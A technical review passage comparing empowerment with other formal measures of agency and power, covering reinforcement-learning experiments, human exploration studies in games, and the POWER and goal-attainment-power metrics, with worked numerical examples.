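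A lower bound on empowerment may rank places wrongly if the gap D between the bound and the true value varies from place to place. For a falling pendulum, the network has to recover a whole sequence of pushes from one final position, which many sequences could have produced.

The comparison favours the Gaussian method in some respects. Zhao and colleagues ran all the tests themselves, and judged estimators partly by whether they led to balancing. Their "true" map for the pendulum came from a linear approximation with Gaussian noise, which their method also assumes. They call their estimator unbiased, but this can hold only to the extent that the learned channel matches the world. As in the previous experiments, the formula assumes equal noise in every state, so it doesn't penalise a state where actions have unreliable effects unless those effects are also weaker on average.

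### Reacting along the way

Open-loop empowerment considers only fixed action sequences, while process empowerment considers rules that can choose each action based on what the agent has observed so far. The two are equal in a world without noise, because the agent can predict every observation from its actions and gains nothing by waiting to see them. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) presents three small worlds where letting the agent react during its action sequence makes a large difference. Salge and colleagues had expected it to make little difference in most scenarios.

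In the first world, a bridge three steps long crosses water from a narrow strip of land to a large open area. Falling in is permanent and reduces empowerment to zero. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. If this happens on 30% of steps, a fixed sequence of three actions has a 34% chance of running without interruption, and after an interruption it continues unchanged. Open-loop empowerment therefore dips in the middle of the bridge, and an agent that always moves towards higher values stays on the narrow strip. Process empowerment, which accounts for the agent's ability to correct its course, rises steadily across the bridge.

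The second world is a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. A fixed plan pushes the agent to the right at every step, so an agent starting in the middle row would get trapped in the obstacle. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani mixed this plan with moves towards higher empowerment, looking three steps ahead. Without noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guided the agent round the obstacle. When 20% of steps were random, only process empowerment did. On a circular racetrack, where the plan sometimes steered the agent off the track, process empowerment kept it going with 25% noise, while open-loop empowerment failed almost completely.

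These worlds are tiny, the agent knows their dynamics, and the experimenters designed them to bring out the difference. They do test the second entropy, H(S'|A), in a way the pendulum experiments didn't, since noise here makes some places much less controllable than others. They also show that part of this entropy may arise because the calculation doesn't let the agent respond.

But process empowerment, as Tiomkin, Salge and Polani define it, measures more than control. It is the largest mutual information between the final state and everything that came before it, including the intermediate observations:

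max over rules of I(S_final; earlier observations, actions)

Suppose a coin lands on a table after the first step and stays there. The agent can then predict the last observation from the first, so it has 1 bit of process empowerment even though its actions can't affect the coin. In a noisy world, some of the gap between the two measures may therefore come from variety that the agent observed but didn't cause. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani point out that their definition includes the effects of noise, and describe a purer version that would count only the effects of actions. They kept the broader definition because an extension of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute it, and they don't yet have a similar algorithm for the purer one.

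### Agents with only one drive

SMiRL, the surprise-minimising method of Berseth and colleagues, did well in environments that become disordered on their own. Its agents learned without any task reward to play Tetris, survive in scenes from the shooting game Doom, and keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

In Tetris, familiarity can substitute for a score. The agent's model records how often each cell of the board has been full or empty. If a cell has been empty 90% of the time, finding it empty again gives a reward of −0.15 bits, and finding it full gives −3.32 bits. Since the board starts empty, letting blocks pile up lowers the reward, and clearing rows brings back familiar states. In another game, enemies chased the agent through a house with a quiet, safe room. The doors were in new positions each time, so the agent had to accept more surprise at first to reach that room.

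Berseth and colleagues judge whether an environment suits surprise minimisation by comparing three agents: one that minimises surprise, one that seeks novelty, and one that acts at random. In a stable world, the random agent's states have almost as little entropy as the surprise minimiser's, so the surprise minimiser has little to learn. In an unstable world, disorder already exposes the random agent to plenty of variety, and an agent needs skill to reduce that variety. They chose unstable worlds for their tests, and found that adding surprise minimisation to the ordinary task reward sped up learning considerably more than adding novelty seeking did.

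Belikov describes a common remedy for novelty-seeking agents that get stuck watching noise. A network learns to guess the agent's action from two consecutive states, and the agent measures novelty in that network's internal features instead of in the raw images. Static on a screen doesn't help identify the action, so the features tend to exclude it. The agent still seeks wide coverage, but mainly of things it can affect. This is arguably closer to the intuitive idea of "wide coverage and predictable effects" than empowerment is, and it uses the same guessing task as Mohamed and Rezende's estimator.

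Belikov also warns that measuring novelty relative to the latest batch of experience can hide a loss of coverage. If the agent rescales novelty scores within each batch, small differences between nearly identical episodes can score as high as real discoveries did earlier in training.

The surprise-adaptive agent that Hugessen and colleagues built in 2024 uses almost the same comparison with random behaviour, but to choose between seeking and avoiding surprise. Suppose random actions give the visited states an entropy of 3 bits, seeking surprise raises it to 3.2 and avoiding surprise lowers it to 1. The agent would come to favour avoiding surprise, because a change of 2 bits shows more influence over its world than a change of 0.2. In a still maze, it would come to favour seeking surprise. Their results with the maze and the butterflies are good evidence that neither drive suits every environment.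 The rule for choosing between them is also closer to empowerment, since it measures how much difference the agent's behaviour makes.

### Empowerment against maximum occupancy

The pendulum agents support the complaint that empowered agents settle into one deterministic behaviour, since they calculate what many random pushes could do and then hold the pendulum still. But an agent's behaviour depends partly on how it uses its empowerment values. Mohamed and Rezende list several options. The agent can step to the state with the highest value, plan for the largest total over a long period, or use the change in empowerment between states to guide its learning. It can also draw its actions from the distribution that attains the capacity, which would keep its behaviour varied. Mohamed and Rezende consider the choice between these rules an open research question.

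Simulations that compare empowerment with maximum occupancy therefore compare action rules as well as objectives. They also tend to use varied behaviour as the measure of performance, and maximum occupancy directly rewards varied actions. The maximum-occupancy agent's frequent trips between food sources in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid are impressive mainly because the agent also kept itself fed.

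In the earlier simulations by Ramírez-Ruiz, Moreno-Bote and colleagues, which included agents based on free energy, every agent saw the full state of its world. The free-energy agents therefore faced no ambiguity and had only the risk term to lower. By default, the maximum-occupancy agent is rewarded only for the entropy of its actions, which protects it from the noisy TV because random pictures bring it no reward. But the default results therefore provide little evidence about the version that seeks variety in states. The 2026 grid was more demanding because the agent saw only part of its world.

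### Skills that stay close to home

Skill-learning methods apply mutual information to whole patterns of behaviour. In DIAYN, short for "diversity is all you need", the agent draws a code Z at random at the start of each episode and behaves according to that code. Each code is a skill. A network tries to guess the code from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns

log2 q(z|s) − log2 p(z)

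for each state, plus a bonus for varied actions. The main part of this objective is I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z), which looks like a formula for wide coverage by predictable skills. S here is any state from the episode, and Z takes the place of the action.

Skills can be easy to tell apart even if they don't take the agent far. Belikov imagines an agent that starts at the centre of a disc. It can divide the disc into slices, one for each skill, and stay near the centre. Suppose there are eight equally likely skills, the disc has a radius of ten metres, and each skill spreads its visits evenly over its slice. The mutual information is then 3 bits, the most that eight skills can achieve. If every skill keeps within one metre of the centre, the agent covers only 1% of the area. H(S) and H(S|Z) both fall by 6.64 bits, so the mutual information is still 3 bits and the agent has no reason to go further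 out.

Training can also discourage exploration. At a familiar point in the correct slice, the network assigns the correct skill a probability of 1, and the agent receives a reward of 3 bits. If the network assigns equal probability to all eight skills at an unfamiliar point, the reward there is zero. A network that has learned to identify skills by direction may still recognise the slice farther out, but the reward is then still 3 bits, so the agent gains nothing by travelling farther.

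A skill learner that models outcomes instead of guessing codes has the same problem. It rewards log2 p(s|z) − log2 p(s), and usually estimates p(s) by averaging the predictions for different skills. Where every skill's model gives s the same tiny probability, the average is equally tiny and the reward is again 0 bits. So the general novelty bonus that a poor model m produced in the earlier example disappears when the agent builds m from its own action-based predictions.

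Zhao and colleagues included one skill learner of each type in their comparison. Both gave roughly the right map of empowerment for the ball in the box, with high values in the middle and low ones near the walls, but neither gave the right map for the pendulum. Switching between the two forms was therefore not enough to recover empowerment, though the comparison didn't test how much of the state space the skills covered, and neither method was designed to balance a pendulum.

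Increasing the number of skills may also do little to improve coverage. Belikov notes that it can produce thinner slices, and that knowing many distinguishable skills doesn't guarantee that the agent can reach a particular goal. He suggests adding a reward for distance from the other states in a batch, which would push the skills outward. He also suggests letting DIAYN learn the basic skills and using empowerment over several steps to train the choice between them. On the disc, an agent trained this way could be rewarded for the different places it reached by using skills one after another, so it would no longer be limited to a single slice.

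## What studies of people exploring games show

Researchers choose an artificial agent's goals, but they have to infer a person's goals from that person's choices. Games with no set goal are convenient for this because players make thousands of recorded choices without a score to maximize.

### An alchemy game

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play in the online game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air, and tries to make new elements by combining two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. New elements stay in the player's inventory. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The data cover 29,493 players and almost 4.7 million attempts. On average, players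 tried 158 combinations and found 51 elements.

Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of distinct elements it can produce when combined with other elements. "Human" can produce 83 and "alien" only one, a UFO. A combination has the same value as the element it makes, so combining life with clay to make a human is worth 83, and combining life with space to make an alien is worth 1.

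Players don't know these numbers in advance, so the model needs an estimate of what they might expect. Brändle and colleagues trained two neural networks on word vectors, which represent words by how people use them in text. One predicts whether a combination will work, and the other predicts what it will make. The predictions and the counts together give each combination an expected value.

The rival account is that players favour elements they have seldom used. It gives each element e the value

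U_e = √(log T / (t_e + 1))

where T is the number of attempts so far and t_e is the number of times the player has used e. An element the player has never used therefore scores three times as much as one used eight times.

To compare the accounts, Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player chose with a random one they could have chosen instead. The best model used both empowerment (regression coefficient 0.38) and uncertainty (0.22). But in checks on simulated data, the researchers could not fully distinguish a preference for rarely used elements from random choice, so the uncertainty coefficient is weak evidence of a drive for variety.

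A simpler explanation is that players want their combinations to work. Failed combinations make nothing and so have no empowerment, so the two motives often predict the same choice. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. This isn't strictly comparable with the original 0.38, because the new analysis used the game's true counts instead of the networks' estimates, but it suggests that much of the original effect came from a preference for success. A different control for success gave 0.12. Both effects are small but, with millions of choices, statistically clear.

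Players were also more likely to continue after making empowering elements, but less likely to continue after a success in itself, perhaps because they liked to finish on a discovery.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with two smaller versions of the game. Both had the same 345 discoverable elements and the same rules for combining them, but one had scrambled pictures and meaningless words for names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 among the 97 people who played the normal version and −0.05 among the 98 who played the scrambled one, while the coefficient for uncertainty was 0.09 in both. The effect therefore depends on players' knowledge of what things like fire and clay can do. The experimenters paid 10 cents per new element, which gave people a financial reason to look for productive ones, but the online players showed a similar preference without pay.

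### A count instead of a capacity

In bits, the count of 83 becomes 6.39, because a player who has "human" and every other element can choose a partner for it and get one of 83 products or nothing, which makes 84 outcomes. "Alien" has two outcomes, or 1 bit. Converting to bits doesn't change the ranking of the elements, but it can change the ranking of uncertain combinations. A combination with a 10% chance of making an element with 83 products has an expected count of 8.3, slightly more than one that is certain to make an element with 8. In bits, the first scores 0.64 and the second 3.17. The study's measure therefore gives far more weight to unlikely combinations that could make elements with many products than an average of channel capacities would.

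The measure also includes partners the player hasn't found yet and products the player already has. Channel capacity would instead apply to the player's whole inventory over a stated number of attempts.

Scrambling the names and pictures leaves the capacity unchanged, because the same actions have the same results. Players behaved differently because they no longer knew which actions did what, like the person facing 100 unlabelled switches. Brändle and colleagues' model also does not account for what players learn during the game. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), which applies the game to language models, describes a version of the model that does. After a new discovery, this version raises the values of the elements involved, and after a failure it lowers them slightly.

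The main limitation for the synthesis is that the study can't show people care about reliability, because a combination of elements always gives the same result. H(S'|A) is therefore zero, so a player who wanted only a wide range of possible products would also prefer "human" to "alien". The study is still good evidence that people look ahead to what an element will let them make.

### Scoring the same play on three objectives

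*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a richer game, Crafter, which is based on Minecraft. Du and colleagues had presented early results at a workshop in 2023. In Crafter, players gather food and materials, make tools and fight monsters. The study's 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal and no visible score. Children took over 1,300 actions on average and adults over 2,700.

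Lidayan and colleagues scored each player's record on state entropy, information gain and empowerment. Information gain here measures how often the player tried something new, with repeated attempts counting for less. To score empowerment, they estimated each state's one-step value from the player's own experience and added up the results. They compared these scores with the share of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe, that each player reached.

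In adults, all three objectives correlated positively with this progress. In children, entropy and empowerment did, but information gain did not. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried many actions that had no effect, which raised their information gain without helping them progress.

These correlations don't show what the players wanted. Someone who is good at the game or tries harder will reach more milestones and pass through more states, which can raise every score at once.

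Adding up empowerment over states makes it especially hard to separate from coverage. A player with 2 bits of control in each of 20 states scores 40 bits, twice as much as one with the same control in 10. Untried actions add to this problem, because they are treated as equally likely to lead to any state. If there are 100 states, trying one action once in a new state scores 0.96 bits there, since its one known result is easy to distinguish from a random one. Lidayan and colleagues found that entropy rose quickly and then levelled off while empowerment kept rising steadily, and suggest that people may seek variety first and control later. Their method of calculating empowerment could explain some of this pattern.

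Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared the same three objectives but scored artificial agents instead of people. They recorded up to seven agents in each of four games, three from Atari and one from Minecraft, giving 26 combinations of agent and game. They reduced each screen to an image of 8 by 8 pixels and measured an agent's similarity to human players by the overlap between the images each had seen. Across the 26 combinations, this similarity had a correlation of 0.89 with the entropy of the agent's images, 0.79 with information gain and 0.66 with empowerment.

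The ranking appears to favour variety, but the similarity measure depends on which images an agent reaches. One of the agents did nothing, and its very low scores strengthen the correlations. Calculated from the published values for the game Breakout, the correlation between similarity and empowerment is about 0.93 with this agent included and 0.32 without it. For entropy, the correlations are 0.95 and 0.80.

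Matusch and colleagues describe their games as close to deterministic, since over 80% of image-action combinations led to only one next image. Their empowerment score is the mutual information an agent actually achieved over one step, so the difference between 0.66 and 0.89 mainly reflects whether variety is measured from one state or over a whole run, and has little to do with reliability.

### Equal variety, different reliability

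A better experiment would offer people options with the same outcome entropy H(S') but different values of H(S'|A). Someone who wanted only variety would have no preference, while someone who sought empowerment would choose the option with more predictable outcomes.

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, used almost the opposite design. They asked 24 students to choose between virtual rooms, each with two slot machines that gave coloured tokens. Every machine gave one colour 70% of the time and another 30%. In some rooms the two machines had the same probabilities, and in others one machine's most likely colour never came from the other. They kept what they call outcome entropy at 0.88 bits in every room, but this is H(S'|A). If someone uses both machines equally often, H(S') is 0.88 bits in a room with matching machines and 1.58 bits in a room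 with different ones. The mutual information is therefore 0 bits with matching machines and 0.70 bits with different ones.

The students clearly preferred rooms with different machines when the expected payments were equal. But those rooms also offered more variety, and having two different machines was useful protection because the token values sometimes changed after a student had chosen a room, even though the money was imaginary. In some rounds, a room with matching machines paid an average of $2.30 per play and the mixed room paid $1.95. But the mixed room had one machine worth $2.30 and one worth $1.60, so a student who used only the better machine would have lost nothing by choosing that room.

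In a second experiment, Mistry and Liljeholm had a computer alternate between the machines in some rooms. This kept the variety of tokens but removed the person's control over them. They conclude from the two experiments that flexible control may have value in itself. However, comparing self-play with automatic play also tests whether people like making choices at all, not only whether they want their choices to be reliable.

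*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes a way to make choices less reliable while still letting people choose: the computer sometimes swaps the selected picture for the other one. If people select both pictures equally often, the variety of outcomes, H(S'), stays at 1 bit however often the computer swaps them. Swapping on a quarter of the trials would raise the unpredictability of the outcome given the choice, H(S'|A), from 0 to 0.81 bits and reduce the mutual information to 0.19 bits.

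Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) made the direct comparison in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*. They showed 80 children aged 5 to 10 and 120 adults three machines that turned a star into another star. In the first machine, a larger slot always produced a larger star. The second produced stars of random size whichever slot was used, and the third always produced stars of the same size. Participants then said which machine they would keep to "work to make new things" and which they would keep to have more things to play with.

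The entropies in the table assume that people use the three slots equally often and that the random machine produces each size equally often. Some of the percentages come from the study's test statistics. (Yiu and colleagues print 66.7% for adults who chose the random machine for work, but their statistic corresponds to 8 people out of 120.)

| Machine | H(S') | H(S'\|A) | Mutual information | Work: children / adults | Play: children / adults |
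|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size depends on slot | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 49% / 75% | 31% / 59% |
| Random size | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 20% / 7% | 35% / 20% |
| Always the same size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% / 18% | 34% / 21% |

The first two machines have equal variety and differ only in reliability. Both age groups strongly preferred the reliable one for work, but reliability is useful to anyone with something to make, so play is a better test of what people seek for its own sake. When playing, adults still preferred the reliable machine, but less strongly, while children's choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines.

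Some children may not have understood the machines. When asked to make an extra-small star, only 46% of them picked the correct slot, compared with 81% of adults. But the children's answers about work were far from evenly split, so confusion alone is unlikely to explain their answers about play. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children may be especially interested in information, which a random machine seems to offer. The results therefore suggest that adults prefer controllable variety, and that children do so mainly when they have a purpose for it. Each answer was a single hypothetical choice made after watching a demonstration, so the study shows less about how people explore over time than the game studies do.

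In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine's slots controlled either the star's size or its brightness, while the other feature varied at random. About 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the size machine to make things bigger, and 71% of children and 88% of adults chose the brightness machine to make things brighter. People could evidently ignore noise in a feature they didn't need. Both machines have 1.58 bits of empowerment, so these choices show that people recognised which feature they could control, but don't show that they preferred the option with more control.

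## Empowerment against other formal measures of power

Empowerment might be a good measure of power even though the evidence that people seek it is mixed. Unlike a theory of motivation, a measure of power doesn't have to predict what people will choose, only how much they could bring about from a given position. The main alternative measures are based on goals instead of information. They score a position by how well someone in it could get whatever they might turn out to want.

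### Outcomes that nobody chose

The simplest measure of power is a count of the states an agent might end up in. Without noise, this count ranks positions in the same order as empowerment, but when there is noise, it also includes outcomes the agent can't choose.

A slot machine with one handle and 1,000 equally likely displays has 1,000 possible outcomes, or 9.97 bits, but the player cannot influence which display comes up. H(S') and H(S'|A) are both 9.97 bits, so the player's empowerment is zero. A hotel guest with three light switches can produce only eight combinations, but can choose any of them, and so has 3 bits of empowerment. If one of the three lamps starts going on and off at random, there are still eight possible combinations, but the guest's empowerment falls to 2 bits.

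This is the main reason to include the second term in a measure of power. Without it, the casino visitor would rank far above the guest.

### Means that suit most ends

Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, gives a different argument. It rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that most final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying alive and gathering knowledge and resources. A novelist and a mountaineer, for example, can both use money and good health. Cannell concludes that someone who plans far enough ahead for another person's empowerment will do nearly the same things as someone who plans for that person's actual values. He proposes human empowerment as an aim for AI systems, which could then help people without first learning in detail what they value.

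In the discussion below the essay, Cannell states the claim as a limit. Let V be a person's true values, P a measure of power, and β a discount factor that makes later results count for less. As β approaches 1, the best plan for P approaches the best plan for V, for a wide class of values. He offers no proof there. The argument supports seeking power in general, so it doesn't show that P should be a channel capacity. Cannell thinks the original formula needs repair, since an agent in front of a mirror, or one typing an "echo" command, can control its own input almost completely without affecting the world much. He prefers to use the state of the world as the outcome.

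Several commenters objected that people often give up options on purpose, as when a tourist boards a submarine or a protester has a friend tie them to a tree. A system that maximised a person's empowerment would steer them towards saving money and never spending it. Cannell replies that spending often converts one kind of empowerment into another, as when money spent on an evening out strengthens a friendship. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception, and would use a learned model of people's short-term desires.

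These objections count against empowerment as a goal, but only slightly against it as a measure of power, because the protester does have less power while tied to the tree.

### Averaging over rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state a number. The agent collects the number for each state it visits, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later states count for less. If V*_R(s) is the best total that any policy could collect from state s, then

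POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The factor in front rescales the total to the scale of a single reward, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards of different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can pick either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such rewards. With k states to pick from, the value is k/(k + 1). An agent that can visit its preferred state only every other step has a POWER of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

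POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only reward function rewarded being dead, a dead agent would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer under at least half of the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

They also show that more POWER isn't always better for most goals. In one of their examples, an agent can take a longer route that keeps three final states open, with a POWER of 3/4, or a more direct route that leads to only two of them, with a POWER of 2/3. But the direct route is better for two thirds of randomly chosen reward functions, because it can usually reach the best of the three final states. This is only a small problem for Cannell's argument, since a patient agent loses very little by taking the longer route.

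### The horizon and the path

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER gives sensible results in cases where empowerment doesn't. In one of their examples, a state's n-step empowerment has one value when n is even and another when n is odd, so it doesn't converge as the horizon n grows.

A night watchman's rounds can produce this pattern. He starts in his office, walks to either of two posts, returns to the office and sets out again. After an odd number of steps he could be at either post, so his empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number he is always in the office, so his empowerment is 0 bits. His POWER changes smoothly with γ and approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

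The other two examples are structures with the same empowerment at every horizon, although the agent has more control over its path in one of them. They can be pictured as railway networks on which a traveller spends a day in one of two towns and then goes to one of two ports for good. Each town has a line to a different port on the sparse network, and lines to both ports on the full network. Empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon on both networks. But the full network allows four journeys and the sparse one only two, so the traveller can always combine a preferred town with a preferred port only on the full network. With γ at 0.5 and independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.667 on the full network and 0.617 on the sparse one.

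Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment might handle these cases, perhaps one that measures the capacity between actions and whole trajectories under fixed policies. That version handles the illustrations above. Over whole journeys, the traveller has 2 bits on the full network and 1 bit on the sparse one. A watchman who must follow a fixed rule can pick a post and always go to it, and his path shows which post he picked, so he has 1 bit at every horizon above zero. Tiomkin and colleagues' generalised empowerment already allows the whole path to count as the outcome.

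The examples therefore count more against measuring a single final state than against channel capacity. Turner and colleagues also call the choice of horizon arbitrary, but POWER also requires choosing a discount factor and a set of reward functions. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better" than empowerment, which is about as much as the examples support.

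### Noise lowers POWER too

None of those examples turns on noise, where empowerment has its clearest advantage over counting states. But POWER has the same advantage. Turner proves that one can also write it as an average, over reward functions, of the best expected value from the next state onwards. If each outcome is a state that the agent then stays in, the discount factor cancels and leaves

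POWER = average over R of [max over a of Σ p(s'|a)R(s')]

The agent has to choose its action before chance decides the outcome, so it can secure only the average reward of that action's possible outcomes. Averages vary less than single rewards, so noise leaves the agent with less to gain from choosing well.

The casino visitor's POWER is 0.5, the same as that of someone who can never leave one state. In the three rooms compared earlier, POWER is 0.8 for the four doors and 0.5 for both the random screen and the sealed room, which is the same ranking empowerment gives. Like empowerment, any measure rewards predictability if the agent has to choose before it knows the random outcome and is scored only on the expected result of its choice.

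Irrelevant noise affects the two measures differently, though. Adding the random screen to the room with four doors leaves empowerment at 2 bits. If every combination of place and picture has its own independent reward, POWER falls from 0.8 to about 0.57, because the agent can choose the place but not the picture. POWER stays at 0.8 only if the rewards depend on the place alone.

### Counting attainable goals

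Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, set out to design a measure of human power that an AI system could use as its objective. They object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their own measure, a goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each goal g, C(g) is the chance that the person would attain it, reduced if attaining it takes a long time. Goal-attainment power is

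log2 Σ C(g)^z

where the sum runs over all possible goals and z is the reliability preference. Someone who can choose among k goals and be certain of attaining whichever they choose has log2 k bits, as with empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. The order of the goals must not matter, power must rise with the chance of attaining each goal, a change in one goal's chance must not affect how the others compare, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Together, these conditions imply that the measure depends on a sum with one term for each goal. Another axiom requires that reducing every chance by the same factor, as a uniform delay would, leaves the ranking of situations unchanged, so each term must be the goal's chance raised to a fixed exponent. The logarithm comes from requiring that power adds up across independent situations, where the chance of attaining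 two goals together is the product of their separate chances.

Under the reliability axiom, power increases when some probability of success shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so z must be greater than 1. For example, suppose one doctor cures disease A 40% of the time and disease B 60% of the time, while a second doctor always cures one of them and never the other. A patient equally likely to have either disease has a 50% chance of a cure with each doctor. At z = 1 the doctors have equal power, because 0.4 + 0.6 = 0 + 1. At z = 2 the second doctor has more, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 and 0² + 1² = 1.

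It is debatable whether the second doctor is more powerful. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) explain that they chose z > 1 to give an AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty. This is a good reason to build the preference into a machine's objective, but it doesn't show that the ordinary concept of power includes that preference.

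### A bound on weighted empowerment

Heitzig and Potham connect their measure to empowerment in the simplest case, where a person makes one choice, each outcome is a separate goal, and the person always picks the action most likely to attain the goal. Let c(s') be the best chance that any action gives of reaching outcome s'. Their Proposition 3 then states that

max over p(a) of [H(S') − zH(S'|A)] ≤ log2 Σ c(s')^z

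At z = 1 the left side is empowerment. At higher values, noise counts for more than variety does.

The proof comes down to two inequalities. Since no action gives s' a better chance than c(s'), the average of log2 p(s'|a), which is −H(S'|A), can't exceed the average of log2 c(s'). The left side is therefore at most

Σ p(s') log2 [c(s')^z / p(s')]

This is an average of logarithms, so it cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The probabilities p(s') cancel in the average of c(s')^z / p(s'), so that average is at most Σ c(s')^z, which gives the right side.

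For z = 1, the result partly answers the complaint that empowerment has nothing to do with goals. If someone has E bits of empowerment, the highest probabilities they can give to each possible outcome add up to at least 2^E. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar bounds hold for sequences of decisions.

The two sides of the inequality can be far apart when a failed action often leads to an outcome that another action produces more reliably.

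### How much noise should count

Under Proposition 3, weighting the two entropies equally is one choice among many, and Heitzig and Potham argue that z = 2 is a natural alternative. With k possible outcomes, goal-attainment power is log2 k if the person can bring about any of them for certain, 0 if the same outcome always follows, and (1 − z)log2 k if every outcome has a chance of 1/k whatever the person does. They interpret the last case as one where nature has all the power and the person has none, and suggest that its value should be as far below zero as the value for full control is above it, which requires z = 2.

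They add that the weighted form of empowerment is especially simple at this value, and that the measure is then closely related to collision entropy, another standard measure of uncertainty. The simple form is

H(S') − 2H(S'|A) = I(A;S') − H(S'|A)

or the bits the person controls minus the bits left to chance. Setting z = 2 therefore gives control and chance equal weight, where empowerment gives equal weight to variety and noise.

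The argument from symmetry is weakened because goal-attainment power is symmetric around zero only in the simplified case, which leaves out the present state. Heitzig and Potham's full measure requires every state, including the present one, to belong to some goal. The person has already attained the goal that contains the present state, so the sum is at least 1 and goal-attainment power can't be negative.

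Equal weighting also has the advantage that irrelevant noise cancels out. Heitzig and Potham support the reliability axiom by saying that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. If the tosses lead to four different outcomes, goal-attainment power at z = 2 is 1 bit for the certain outcomes and 0 bits for the tosses. But if the choice is between tea and coffee, and the coin decides only which of two identical cups the drink comes in, the tosses are the certain outcomes described in more detail. The extra detail lowers goal-attainment power from 1 bit to 0, while empowerment is 1 bit under both descriptions.

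For continuous outcomes, unequal weights also make the result depend on the unit of measurement. For the robot with ten slots on a one-metre track, the formula with z = 2 gives 6.64 bits if position is measured in metres and 0 bits if it is measured in centimetres.

Heitzig and Potham are aware of the problem. In the earlier version, they avoid treating each individual state as a goal, partly because such a set of goals would work poorly if someone made the model of the world more detailed. Broader goals, such as "a cup of tea, whichever cup", solve the problem, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

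### Two certain outcomes against four uncertain ones

Comparing two states shows how much the choice of measure matters. In state X, an agent can choose either of two outcomes and be certain of getting it. In state Y, it can pull one of four levers, each of which produces its own outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three levers' outcomes with probability 0.1. Every outcome is final, so discounting makes no difference.

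In X, empowerment is log2 2 = 1 bit. In Y, the best strategy is to use the levers equally often, which gives H(S') = 2 bits. H(S'|A) is 1.36 bits, so empowerment is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits.

With independent uniform rewards, X has a POWER of 2/3. A lever in Y has an expected reward of 0.6 times its own outcome's reward plus 0.1 times the sum of all four rewards. The largest of the four rewards averages 0.8 and their sum averages 2, so Y has a POWER of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.68.

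Goal-attainment power in X is 1 bit for any z. In Y it is log2(4 × 0.7) = 1.49 bits at z = 1 and log2(4 × 0.49) = 0.97 bits at z = 2. The table also includes the choice between two coin tosses, and its last column shows how reliable the levers in Y must be for Y to equal X.

| Measure | X | Two coin tosses | Y | Reliability at which Y equals X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 81% |
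| POWER | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.680 | 67% |
| Goal-attainment power, z = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 50% |
| Goal-attainment power, z = 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 71% |

Empowerment penalises Y more than the other measures do, but it doesn't penalise the coin tosses at all. The two tosses lead to separate pairs of outcomes, so you can always tell from the outcome which toss the person chose. In Y you can't always tell, because each lever sometimes produces the outcomes of the others.

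Goal-attainment power depends only on the best chance of reaching each goal, so where failures lead doesn't affect it. Suppose an engineer rewires Y so that each lever has a 0.3 chance of failing and always fails into the next lever's outcome. Goal-attainment power doesn't change, but empowerment rises from 0.64 to 1.12 bits, which puts Y above X. Goal-attainment power is the better measure for someone who wants only one particular outcome, because the rewiring makes no difference to them, while empowerment is better for someone who wants to use the levers to send a message.

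Different parameter choices could easily reverse the close results. Under goal-attainment power, X ranks above Y at the recommended z of 2, but Y ranks above X for any z below about 1.94. The ranking under POWER depends on how hard the goals are to satisfy. If each outcome independently has a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, Y ranks higher when p is below about 0.54, and X ranks higher when it is above. At p = 0.1, the values are 0.25 for Y and 0.19 for X, because a person with rare tastes needs many options. At p = 0.9, they are 0.96 for Y and 0.99 for X, because almost any outcome will do and reliability matters more.

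No fact about X and Y decides between these answers. Each measure corresponds to a different use for power.

### Stakes

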